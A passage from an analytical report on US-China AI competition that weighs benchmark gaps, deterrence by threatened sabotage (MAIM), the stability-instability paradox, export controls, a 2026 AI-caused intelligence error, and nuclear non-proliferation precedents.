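It then rescales ability so that 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives the American model about 12 times the odds. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, but the two would be less than five percentage points apart on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves 95% of the time. The actual results followed this pattern. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on one set of competition mathematics, but 44% to 78% on an unpublished programming test.

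Even a good benchmark can fail to show how well AI does practical work. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), an article on Stanford University's AI Index, reports that the best models exceed people on tests of science and coding but lag at real-world tasks, where robots succeed 12% of the time. If a treaty relied on the science and coding tests, its parties could therefore overrate what a country's AI can do outside a computer. Tests of practical work would be more informative, but they take longer and each covers only one kind of job.

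All these tests also require access to the model. If a company keeps its strongest system for its own use, a foreign government that tests every system on sale still won't know how capable the best current system is.

### Misjudging a rival

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Arnold argues that errors of this kind could make MAIM fail in two ways. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new model design that needs few chips and fail to act in time.

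Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed threats, and vice versa. Suppose that one in twenty large Chinese chip purchases is part of a bid for superintelligence, and that American analysts flag 90% of those purchases but also 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 purchases, they would flag 45 that were part of a bid and 95 that were harmless, so about two in three alarms would be false. If they demanded stronger evidence, they would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the real bids.

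Arnold wants governments to track chips, compute and data centres, as well as algorithms, model designs and more efficient uses of data. That means spying on many companies, including at least a dozen in the United States that develop advanced models. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal the technology too, so the victim cannot tell whether the spying is meant to preserve the balance or upset it. A state that fears sabotage also has a reason to spread false information that makes its AI look weaker than it is.

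Arnold's main example of a missed advance is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. The example is imperfect because R1 did not put China ahead. On Epoch AI's index, it scored about three points below OpenAI's o1, released the month before. American officials had underestimated how cheaply a follower could keep up, whereas MAIM depends on noticing when a leader is about to pull away.

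This ambiguity is behind Kreps's fear of the years before AGI. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer frighten another that cannot tell their purpose. In the Cold War "missile gap", for example, many Americans believed around 1960 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had only a handful.

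Photographs could not settle a similar argument about AI. Kreps suggests that governments could track published results, the scale of training and energy use, and audit hardware. She admits that a state which discloses its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. The evidence from 2026 supports her account of the problem better than her proposed solution, since published results made the same Chinese model look either two or eight months behind. She also expects AGI to reduce misunderstanding by simulating how each side would react in a crisis. But if the owner of the first AGI kept it secret, the ambiguity would continue.

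### Does AI capability have a plateau?

Nuclear technology kept improving after the 1960s, but the advantage a superpower could get from having more of it levelled off. AI could reach a similar plateau if the technology stopped improving, or if further improvements stopped changing what one state could do to another.

AI progress shows no sign of stopping. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has since risen at a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

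A limit on the value of the improvements is more plausible. If Fearon is right that no AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power, a rival with better AI might gain wealth and influence but still couldn't safely invade one. In this respect, extra capability would resemble extra warheads. However, this limit would depend on nuclear weapons, and it would disappear if cheaper sensors and interceptors made it possible to disarm a nuclear power, as Pimpale fears.

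*Against racing to AGI* suggests how a balance might hold even if AI progress never plateaus. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state might need to be far ahead of its rivals to gain a decisive advantage. If AI advanced through numbered levels, for example, the state might have to reach level 30 while its rivals were at level 15. People who expect a decisive advantage often assume that, at some point, a lead of one level will be enough. If a much larger lead is needed, rivals could keep improving for years without threatening each other's survival, provided that none fell too far behind.

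### What is a six-month lead worth?

Let P(t) be the leader's progress by month t, measured in months of research at today's pace. If the follower takes the same path L months later, the gap between them is

P(t) − P(t − L)

If the follower is L months behind, the capability gap is the progress the leader made in the last L months. If the follower is six months behind and the pace never changes, the leader stays six months' worth of progress ahead.

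Suppose that research runs ten times faster once AI crosses some threshold. The leader crosses it in January and the follower in July. During those six months, the leader makes 60 months' worth of progress at the old pace, while the follower makes six and reaches the threshold. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap in capability has grown tenfold and stays that size for as long as both continue at the faster pace.

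| Follower's delay | Gap at today's pace | Gap if research doubles in speed | Gap if research runs ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months' worth | 12 months' worth | 60 months' worth |
| 3 months | 3 months' worth | 6 months' worth | 30 months' worth |
| 1 month | 1 month's worth | 2 months' worth | 10 months' worth |

The gap lasts only while the leader keeps making progress. If the leader ran out of new ideas or electricity in July and stopped, the follower would catch up by the following January, so a technical plateau would restore the balance by itself. If recursive self-improvement kept research accelerating, and each half-year brought twice as much progress as the last, the gap would double every six months and destroy the balance.

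Faster progress also makes a rival's capability harder to measure. If AI research sped up tenfold and intelligence about the leader took two months to reach the follower's government, that intelligence would miss as much progress as previously took 20 months. The delay would matter less for judging military power, because armies would still need time to build and test what the research made possible.

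### Has AI sped up AI research?

AI does a growing share of AI research and development. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its Claude models has risen from less than 1% to 26%. It also reports that the average OpenAI researcher's AI agents now put in 5.7 workdays a day, up from half a workday. These figures measure activity, which doesn't always lead to discoveries.

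AI can do a large share of the work without speeding it up greatly. If Claude did its 26% at 100 times people's pace and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only about 35% faster. The true gain could be larger, since AI may also help with the work that people lead.

The results show less sign that AI is speeding up research. Epoch AI's index has followed the same straight line since the first reasoning models appeared. It would probably have curved upwards if AI had made research much faster over that period.

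AI can contribute a great deal to research even when progress follows a straight line. This would happen if each new advance took twice as much research as the one before, and AI doubled the speed of research each time. For calculating leads, though, only the overall pace matters, however much of it is due to AI.

In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half of the AI experts gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. This objection is stronger for weapons than for AI software.

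Epoch's index shows no such jump so far. At ten times the present pace, it would rise by 14 points every five weeks instead of every year. A modest speed-up is quite possible. If research now runs 50% faster than before, a six-month delay equals nine months of progress at the old pace. That is uncomfortable for the follower, but far less than the 60 months it would equal at ten times the pace. Other governments might learn of a bigger jump late if it first appeared in models that a company kept private.

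### How far behind is China?

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index, with a range of 4 to 14 months. So the imagined six-month lead is close to the actual average.

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI in 2026 depend on which capability is tested. When Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best public American models at front-end coding (programming the parts of websites and apps that users see). A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers, found the same model well behind at breaking into computers.

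| Source | What it compared | Result for the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months behind |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, on CAISI's own set of tests | About 8 months behind |
| Axios | Kimi K3, on front-end coding | Ahead |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |
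| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, on taking full control of a program through 41 known flaws | Succeeded with none, against an average of 20 for the best models |

For a government worried about attack, the last two rows matter more than websites do.

Some sources express the US-China gap as a percentage. Caixin Global gives Stanford's figure of 2.7%, and in October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Small percentages are poor evidence of parity because the gap can vary widely between tasks. DeepSeek V4 came within 3 points of GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics but trailed it by 34 on programming.

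Estimates of the gap in months also depend on the method, as the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Laboratories release models every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Suppose the best American model scored 140 in January, its successor scored 150 in July, and a Chinese model scores 146 in October. China is nine months behind if the gap is measured from the January model, the last one it has beaten, but three months behind if it is measured from the July model, the next one it has to beat. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a gap of a little over five months. The blogger prefers to fit smooth trends to both countries' models and compare those.

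The gap between American and Chinese models may have widened late in 2026. According to Huxiu, the best Chinese model was 4 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index in January and 18 points behind in December. Part of the change came from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks. Even on the new version, though, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month as American companies released new models. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, citing American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

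### What keeps followers close?

Distillation is one reason why a lead is hard to keep. When a company sells access to its model, rivals can train their own models on its outputs. But they can distil only models they can use, so a laboratory that keeps its best model internal gives them much less to copy. Distillation may also pass on some skills better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly at exploiting software flaws.

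Theft would get around that limit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, with the highest able to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. People generally place AI companies at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much longer than a few months. If a spy could deliver each new American model within a month, China would be only one month behind. Even if AI progress sped up tenfold, that month would equal only ten months of progress at today's pace.

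That calculation assumes the thief can also match the leader's pace. In a recursion, the AI systems are the researchers, and the number of copies a state can run depends on its chips. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek. If DeepSeek stole OpenAI's best model, it could run about one copy for every 36 of OpenAI's. Although this example compares companies rather than countries, it shows why theft may keep rivals close today but help them less once AI does the research.

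Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download. These have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. In cybersecurity, The Decoder reports a British government estimate that the gap is four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so their release does little to help China catch up with the United States, but it limits how far other countries can fall behind if they have enough chips to run the models.

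Catching up may also be easier than leading. *Against racing to AGI* cites an argument by Brundage and Grace Werner that extra compute and data bring smaller and smaller improvements. The leader then has to spend heavily on each advance, while the follower can copy methods that already work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might change if AI kept finding better ways to train AI. These pressures plausibly explain why the American lead has so far mostly stayed between a few months and a year.

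### Why deterrence might be temporary

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if rivals agreed on a limit to AI capability and backed it with threats of sabotage, they could slow AI progress but probably not stop it for good. Sabotage works best against large data centres, but better algorithms and chips keep reducing the hardware a forbidden project needs. Developers are also learning to spread training across many sites. Eventually someone could pass the limit without a large data centre for rivals to find and disable.

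If the hardware needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 400 in five. That rate is only an assumption, but the comparison between Grok 3 and Kimi K2 Thinking shows that large savings can come quickly. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task, because physics sets the amount of material a bomb needs. The International Atomic Energy Agency has for decades treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

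AI progress could also make sabotage harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that well-funded projects may use AI to repair their own software until cyberattacks no longer work. Rivals would then have to rely on missiles, which would risk nuclear war.

The argument is strong against a permanent freeze but weaker against a delay. Sabotage that disabled large data centres would also slow the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so the number of chips needed for the forbidden project might not fall as fast as it does now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves think a few extra years could be valuable, because researchers could use the time to make AI safer and governments could use it to negotiate. To keep the limit in force for longer, the rivals would have to lower the permitted number of chips every year. By the fifth year of the example, they would be policing clusters of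 400 chips, which many ordinary companies and universities could own.

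## Does the stability–instability paradox apply to AI rivalry?

If threats of sabotage kept the United States and China from trying to build superintelligence, even for a few years, the two countries might feel freer to steal each other's models and hack each other's companies. Neither would expect a stolen model to lead to anything much worse. This applies the reasoning of the stability–instability paradox to AI.

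### Why a nuclear stalemate might encourage small wars

Glenn Snyder described the paradox in *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror* (1965). He wrote that the more stable the nuclear balance is, the less stable the overall balance will be "at its lower levels of violence". Robert Jervis restated the idea in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984).

A small attack is worthwhile when

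G > eD

Here G is what the attacker hopes to gain, e is the chance that the attack leads to nuclear war, and D is what the attacker would lose in that war. If G is 5 and D is 1,000, the attack is worthwhile only when e is below 0.5%. Secure second-strike forces should make e smaller, because neither side has to fire its missiles early to avoid losing them. If e falls from 1% to 0.1%, the attacker's expected loss from nuclear war falls from 10 to 1, which is less than G, so the attack becomes worthwhile.

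Snyder noticed that one could argue the opposite. When no country can win with an all-out first strike, one that is losing a small war might use one or two nuclear weapons without setting off a full exchange. Its threat to do so is easier to believe, which makes the small war more dangerous to start. Jervis stressed that governments cannot fully control a war once it begins, so e never reaches zero.

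Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, examines the paradox when nuclear deterrence is unstable. In his formal model, each country's temptation to strike first depends on how well the other could retaliate and on what each expects the other to do. Conventional war becomes much less likely when one of them would gain from a nuclear first strike. If that holds for AI, an unstable rivalry over superintelligence might make governments more careful about small provocations.

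### Kargil

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Over the following winter, Pakistani soldiers, many of them posing as militants, crossed the line that divides Kashmir and occupied heights above the Indian town of Kargil. India discovered them in May 1999 and fought to drive them out with artillery and aircraft, but its forces had orders not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew in July under American pressure. Around a thousand soldiers died, according to the two governments' figures.

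The Kargil war between India and Pakistan looks like a good example of the paradox, since it was a limited war that began a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons. But they had also fought over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, when neither had nuclear weapons.

The political scientist Paul Kapur thinks nuclear weapons did encourage Pakistan, but for a different reason. In *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005), he points out that in Cold War Europe the feared attacker, the Soviet Union, had the stronger conventional army, so a guarantee that war would stay non-nuclear would have helped it. Pakistan had the weaker army, so the same guarantee would have exposed it to a full-scale Indian counterattack. Pakistan was safer because such a counterattack might end in nuclear war.

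Suppose nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 for each country. A raid worth 10 to Pakistan carries a 0.5% risk of nuclear war, an expected loss of 5, so Pakistan goes ahead. Invading Pakistan in reply would be worth 40 to India but carries a 5% risk, an expected loss of 50, so India holds back. If an invasion carried only a 1% risk, India would invade, and Pakistan, expecting this, would not raid. On Kapur's account, the danger of nuclear war made the small attack attractive.

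Kapur explains better than Snyder why Pakistan, the weaker country, attacked India. A country behind in AI might reason as Pakistan did and steal a rival's models, believing the rival would not dare to respond harshly.

### What the statistics show

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) compared pairs of states year by year. Military disputes and wars were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. When both had them, the odds of war were much lower, but there was more low-level conflict. Rauchhaus presents these results as support for the stability–instability paradox.

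The estimate implied that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, a drop too large to believe. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, traced this to a computational error. Numbers this large can arise when one group in the data contains no wars. A standard model then fits slightly better each time it lowers that group's estimated risk, so the estimate keeps falling until the software's settings end the search.

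The historical record is too small to support such a figure anyway. By 2000 there had been only about 600 pair-years, counting one for each year that a pair of states both had nuclear weapons, and many of these belonged to allies such as Britain and France. If each pair would have fought once every 300 years on average without nuclear weapons, there would still have been a 13% chance of no wars over that period.

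Using different methods, Bell and Miller found that two nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight a war with each other, nor significantly more or less likely to have low-level conflict. But with so few cases, they could easily have missed a real effect. Pairs with one nuclear-armed state had more low-level conflict but no more war. Bell and Miller think this is because a state with the bomb takes on wider interests, not because it uses the bomb as a shield against stronger armies. That counts against a general version of Kapur's argument, although Kapur was writing about Pakistan, whose opponent also had nuclear weapons.

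Even that result is disputed. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* objects that Bell and Miller pooled all pairs of states in one model, treating pairs that could hardly fight each other as comparable with neighbours that might. With other methods, the emboldening effect is less robust, while a deterrent effect remains. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, examined international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear-armed states were slower to turn to violence. But nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred, which counts against the expectation that stalemate brings more of them.

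The best recent support for the paradox concerns indirect conflict, in which states oppose each other through third parties, as the superpowers did in Angola. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier results were mixed because researchers had overlooked such conflicts. They find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. Part of the reason may be that nuclear powers tend to be large countries with distant interests, which would compete in other people's wars even without nuclear weapons.

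### AI rivalry short of war

Two kinds of deterrence might make small conflicts over AI feel safe. Nuclear deterrence already exists, and few people expect a stolen model to cause a nuclear war. AI deterrence, such as MAIM, would add a shared fear of sabotage. MAIM is probably not yet in force, so the events of 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence of what would happen under it.

Those years did bring plenty of low-level conflict. In October 2025 China accused the United States of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. In November Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through about 24,000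 fraudulent accounts. The paradox concerns what states choose to do, but companies and individuals carried out some of these acts, perhaps without government orders.

Export controls are the main American weapon in this rivalry. The United States already restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where American officials fear someone might divert them, though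 it exempts many American-owned buyers.

Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that the rule followed closer scrutiny of chip exports after an alleged espionage scandal involving Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer. If so, this fits a pattern in which one side finds a way round a restriction and the other adds a new one. The contest has also moved into third countries, as nuclear rivalries often did, though a licence requirement in Malaysia is far milder than arming one side in a civil war.

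All of this can be explained without the paradox. The United States and its allies began coordinating limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc around 1949, well before the nuclear stalemate. Industrial espionage between the United States and China also long predates any threat to sabotage AI projects. Such acts would support the paradox only if they became more common or bolder because governments had come to trust deterrence to prevent the most serious conflicts.

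### Small gains can change the balance

Rehman, in his Modern War Institute essay, includes the paradox among the Cold War ideas that can still help people think about AI if used with care. It needs care because it assumes that small conflicts don't change the strategic balance. If Pakistan had kept the heights above Kargil, India could still have destroyed Pakistani cities. But a stolen model or a shipment of chips can bring a country closer to the advantage its rival fears.

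The effect depends on who gains. Theft by China would ease its fear of American dominance, but the United States would lose the lead it was counting on. Chip controls have the opposite effect because they extend the American lead. Suppose China, now about seven months behind, could tolerate an American lead of up to a year, and each new control added a month. No single control would seem worth a serious confrontation, but the sixth would put China 13 months behind, more than it could tolerate.

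A government that expects such a series may respond early. If each control does China 5 units of harm and retaliating would do it 20, China would let a single control pass. But if it expected ten controls, which would do 50 units of harm in total, it would have reason to retaliate against the first in the hope of preventing the rest.

The line between the levels is also hard to see because, as Mazarr notes, there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". The language of export policy adds to the confusion. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) calls the chips covered by its November rule "super intelligence (SI) chips". The name may be only branding, but a Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether the United States was protecting a trade advantage or preparing a bid for superintelligence.

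MAIM makes the two levels even harder to separate, because it relies on spying and covert sabotage. A country that found a saboteur in its data centre could not easily tell whether the sabotage was part of ordinary rivalry or the start of a campaign to stop its program entirely.

### Three predictions

The paradox and its critics suggest three ways in which low-level rivalry might develop if states also try to deter bids for superintelligence.

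| Prediction | When to expect it | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More low-level conflict | Governments trust deterrence at the top, and small gains don't threaten it | Theft and hacking increase as trust grows, but responses stay mild |
| Less low-level conflict | Governments fear that a small clash could get out of hand | Each avoids the other's leading AI projects even when it could attack them secretly |
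| Conflict that climbs | Small gains add up, or governments misread each other | Each response is harsher than the act that provoked it |

In its classic form, the stability–instability paradox predicts more low-level conflict, and this prediction fits AI best while neither government thinks superintelligence is close. During that period, spying brings commercial and military benefits at little risk. But this would be true even without AI deterrence, so it isn't evidence that MAIM keeps the conflict small.

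Conflict would decrease only if governments saw the small acts themselves as dangerous. Rehman suggests that feeding deceptive data to a rival's superintelligent system might damage the safeguards that keep it under control, so nuclear powers might agree, openly or tacitly, to leave certain systems alone. RAND's game-theory study of the race to AGI finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) goes further and argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that AI was at least on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. But even if two countries agreed to limit frontier AI, they could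 still steal from each other's companies.

A conflict could escalate even if both governments wanted restraint. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. Belief in a decisive advantage could add to the danger. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises about how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. These exercises show how people reason under pressure, though real leaders would have more to lose than the players.

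Conflict between India and Pakistan has escalated even though both have nuclear weapons. India stayed on its own side of the Line of Control during the Kargil conflict in 1999. In response to later militant attacks, it sent soldiers across the line in 2016, bombed a target in undisputed Pakistani territory in 2019, and fired missiles at several places in Pakistan in May 2025. Four days of fighting followed, in which both sides attacked military bases. The militant attacks killed about 19 people in 2016, 40 in 2019 and 26 in 2025, so death tolls alone don't explain why India's responses grew more severe. Each confrontation ended short of all-out war, but by 2025 India no longer observed the limits it had kept to in 1999.

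### The ship scare of 2026

A military scare that became public in September 2026 might seem to show how a small clash over AI could grow. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that in the spring, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report had wrongly described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

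CNN reported that armed Americans were preparing to board the Chinese ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence (summarised in Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). They found that an analyst had asked an AI chatbot about the ship's manifest and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The analyst had then used AI to write up the finding as a standard report, which apparently made it look more reliable than it was.

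CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode, one of whom said it "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that it could have led to human extinction. Both claims depend on large assumptions about what would have followed a boarding. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors found none, and the accusation led to a bitter diplomatic dispute but no fighting. China had consented to that inspection, so a forced boarding would have been more dangerous, but war would have been far from certain.

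The scare is poor evidence about the paradox. The two countries were not fighting over AI programs, and there is no sign that American commanders ordered the boarding because they thought nuclear deterrence made it safe. The scare is relevant to the chance of escalation, e in the formula above. If faulty AI intelligence makes unintended clashes more likely, small conflicts are more dangerous than governments think. Leaders might avoid small conflicts if they understood this, but otherwise they might enter a larger one by accident.

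### How to tell the predictions apart

Counting incidents would not be enough to show whether the paradox applies to AI rivalry, because AI also makes hacking cheaper. If the cost of an operation falls from $10 million to $2 million, a state that values the result at $5 million now has reason to attempt it, even if deterrence hasn't changed. The count would also miss successful covert operations, so a year with few recorded incidents might reflect restraint or just better concealment.

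The severity of the responses is more informative. If each response is 80% as severe as the act it answers, the exchange dies away, and the total severity of all the acts approaches five times that of the first. If each is 120% as severe, the thirteenth response is more than ten times as severe as the original act. Analysts could also watch whether the targets change, for example from company secrets to the data centres that train the most powerful models. Such a shift would suggest that the barrier between ordinary rivalry and attacks on AI programs was breaking down.

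Export controls are easier to follow than spying, since governments announce them. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for chips and magnets. The next day President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to suspend the new measures for a year. Neither side had threatened to sabotage the other's AI or to use nuclear weapons. They seem to have stopped because of the damage each could do to the other's economy.

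## Is AI too bound up with the economy to be restrained as nuclear technology was?

The United States and China paused their trade fight in October 2025 because each could damage the other's economy. This mutual vulnerability might also discourage them from attacking each other's AI programs. But the more an economy relies on AI, the harder it is for a government to restrain the technology. Nuclear technology raised a milder version of this problem, because governments wanted nuclear power without the spread of nuclear weapons.

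### How governments tried to separate reactors from bombs

Their main answer was the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text is published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). In Article II, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make or acquire them. Article IV affirms every member's "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections and other checks, called safeguards, which must not hamper their economic development.

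The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies the safeguards, mainly by tracking uranium and plutonium. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material a state might be able to make a bomb with. The IAEA's 2022 glossary sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope a uranium bomb needs. The agency estimates that a state would take 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts, but 3 to 12 months to do the same with the low-enriched uranium in reactor fuel, so inspectors have to check plutonium more often.

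These numbers depend on budgets as well as physics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that halving the figure for plutonium would require the IAEA, which is already short of money, to inspect about twice as often. The US Department of Energy uses that halved figure, 4 kilograms. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument for cutting the figures to about an eighth of their current size, or one kilogram for plutonium.

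Inspectors have to count material because they can tell little about a plant's purpose from its equipment. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021) points out. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach the 5% that most power reactors use, but only about 130 more to reach the 93% that weapon designers prefer. The later atoms take more work to remove, but Holdren (2026), in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, calculates that reactor fuel has already had 71% of the enrichment work that bomb material needs. By his figures, the centrifuges that supply one large reactor could instead make enough material each year for about 15 simple bombs, or about 30 of a more efficient design.

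The treaty doesn't say whether the right to peaceful use includes enrichment, as Pandey (2026) notes in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right'*. Governments have disagreed about the extent of that right since the 1960s, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*. Iran shows why this ambiguity matters. Before the strikes of 2025, its centrifuges could not have fuelled even its one power reactor, which runs on Russian fuel. Holdren thinks Iran most likely wanted a weapons option, insurance against losing the Russian supply, and a start on fuelling future reactors. Inspectors could not determine which of these aims mattered most by weighing the uranium.

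Some states crossed the line between civil and military work anyway. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In the early 1990s the IAEA learned that some NPT members had hidden nuclear work at undeclared sites. The agency, which had concentrated on declared sites, then began to examine each country's nuclear activities as a whole.

The NPT is also a poor precedent for restraint between rival great powers, because it exempts them from its main obligations. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that safeguards in China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States cover only selected facilities that those governments have volunteered. Hatz summarises an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other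 and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further. She also describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal for member states to regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits and withhold essential inputs from non-members. That might stop a third country from building superintelligence, but stopping the United States and China, the two leaders in AI, would require a pact that binds them both.

### A much larger business

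Nuclear power supplied about 9% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Executive Summary* (2026). Its share was around 16% in the mid-1990s, the association said in Innovation News Network's *WNA's 2025 Performance Report*. The International Energy Agency put global investment in nuclear power at roughly $75 billion for 2025.

Four American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, plan to invest about ten times as much in 2026. Their forecasts add up to $720 billion to $740 billion (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026; EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026). The total includes Amazon's warehouses, but AI is the main reason it is growing so fast. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

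The companies have already promised much of the money for later years. *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, reports that the four companies and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to leases, buildings, energy and equipment, with some contracts running for decades. The companies also borrow, and Meta alone sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. If governments halted AI development, landlords, lenders and power companies could therefore lose money along with the AI companies.

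Ordinary businesses depend on AI much less than these sums suggest. Microsoft estimates that about a quarter of working-age Americans used AI in late 2025, and fewer than one in five American firms told the Census Bureau around the same time that they used it. Most firms could still manage without AI, whereas France could not quickly shut its nuclear reactors, which supply about two-thirds of its electricity. The cost of restraining AI today would mostly be the loss of the growth that investors expect from it.

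### What makes a technology hard to limit

Whether states can agree to limit a technology depends on more than the size of its industry. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that two other things matter. The first is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on what the equipment looks like, how developers make it, where they put it and how fast an owner can convert it between them. The second is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

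Both affect inspections. If a weapon looks like a civilian product, inspectors have to examine it closely. If the technology has many uses, a close examination may reveal secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty. In this theory, integration therefore matters because it raises the risk of spying during inspections, not because it makes the technology economically costly to give up.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
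|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to identify | Long-range missiles after 1970: treaties with a mix of checks | Warships and aircraft: treaties with few or limited inspections |
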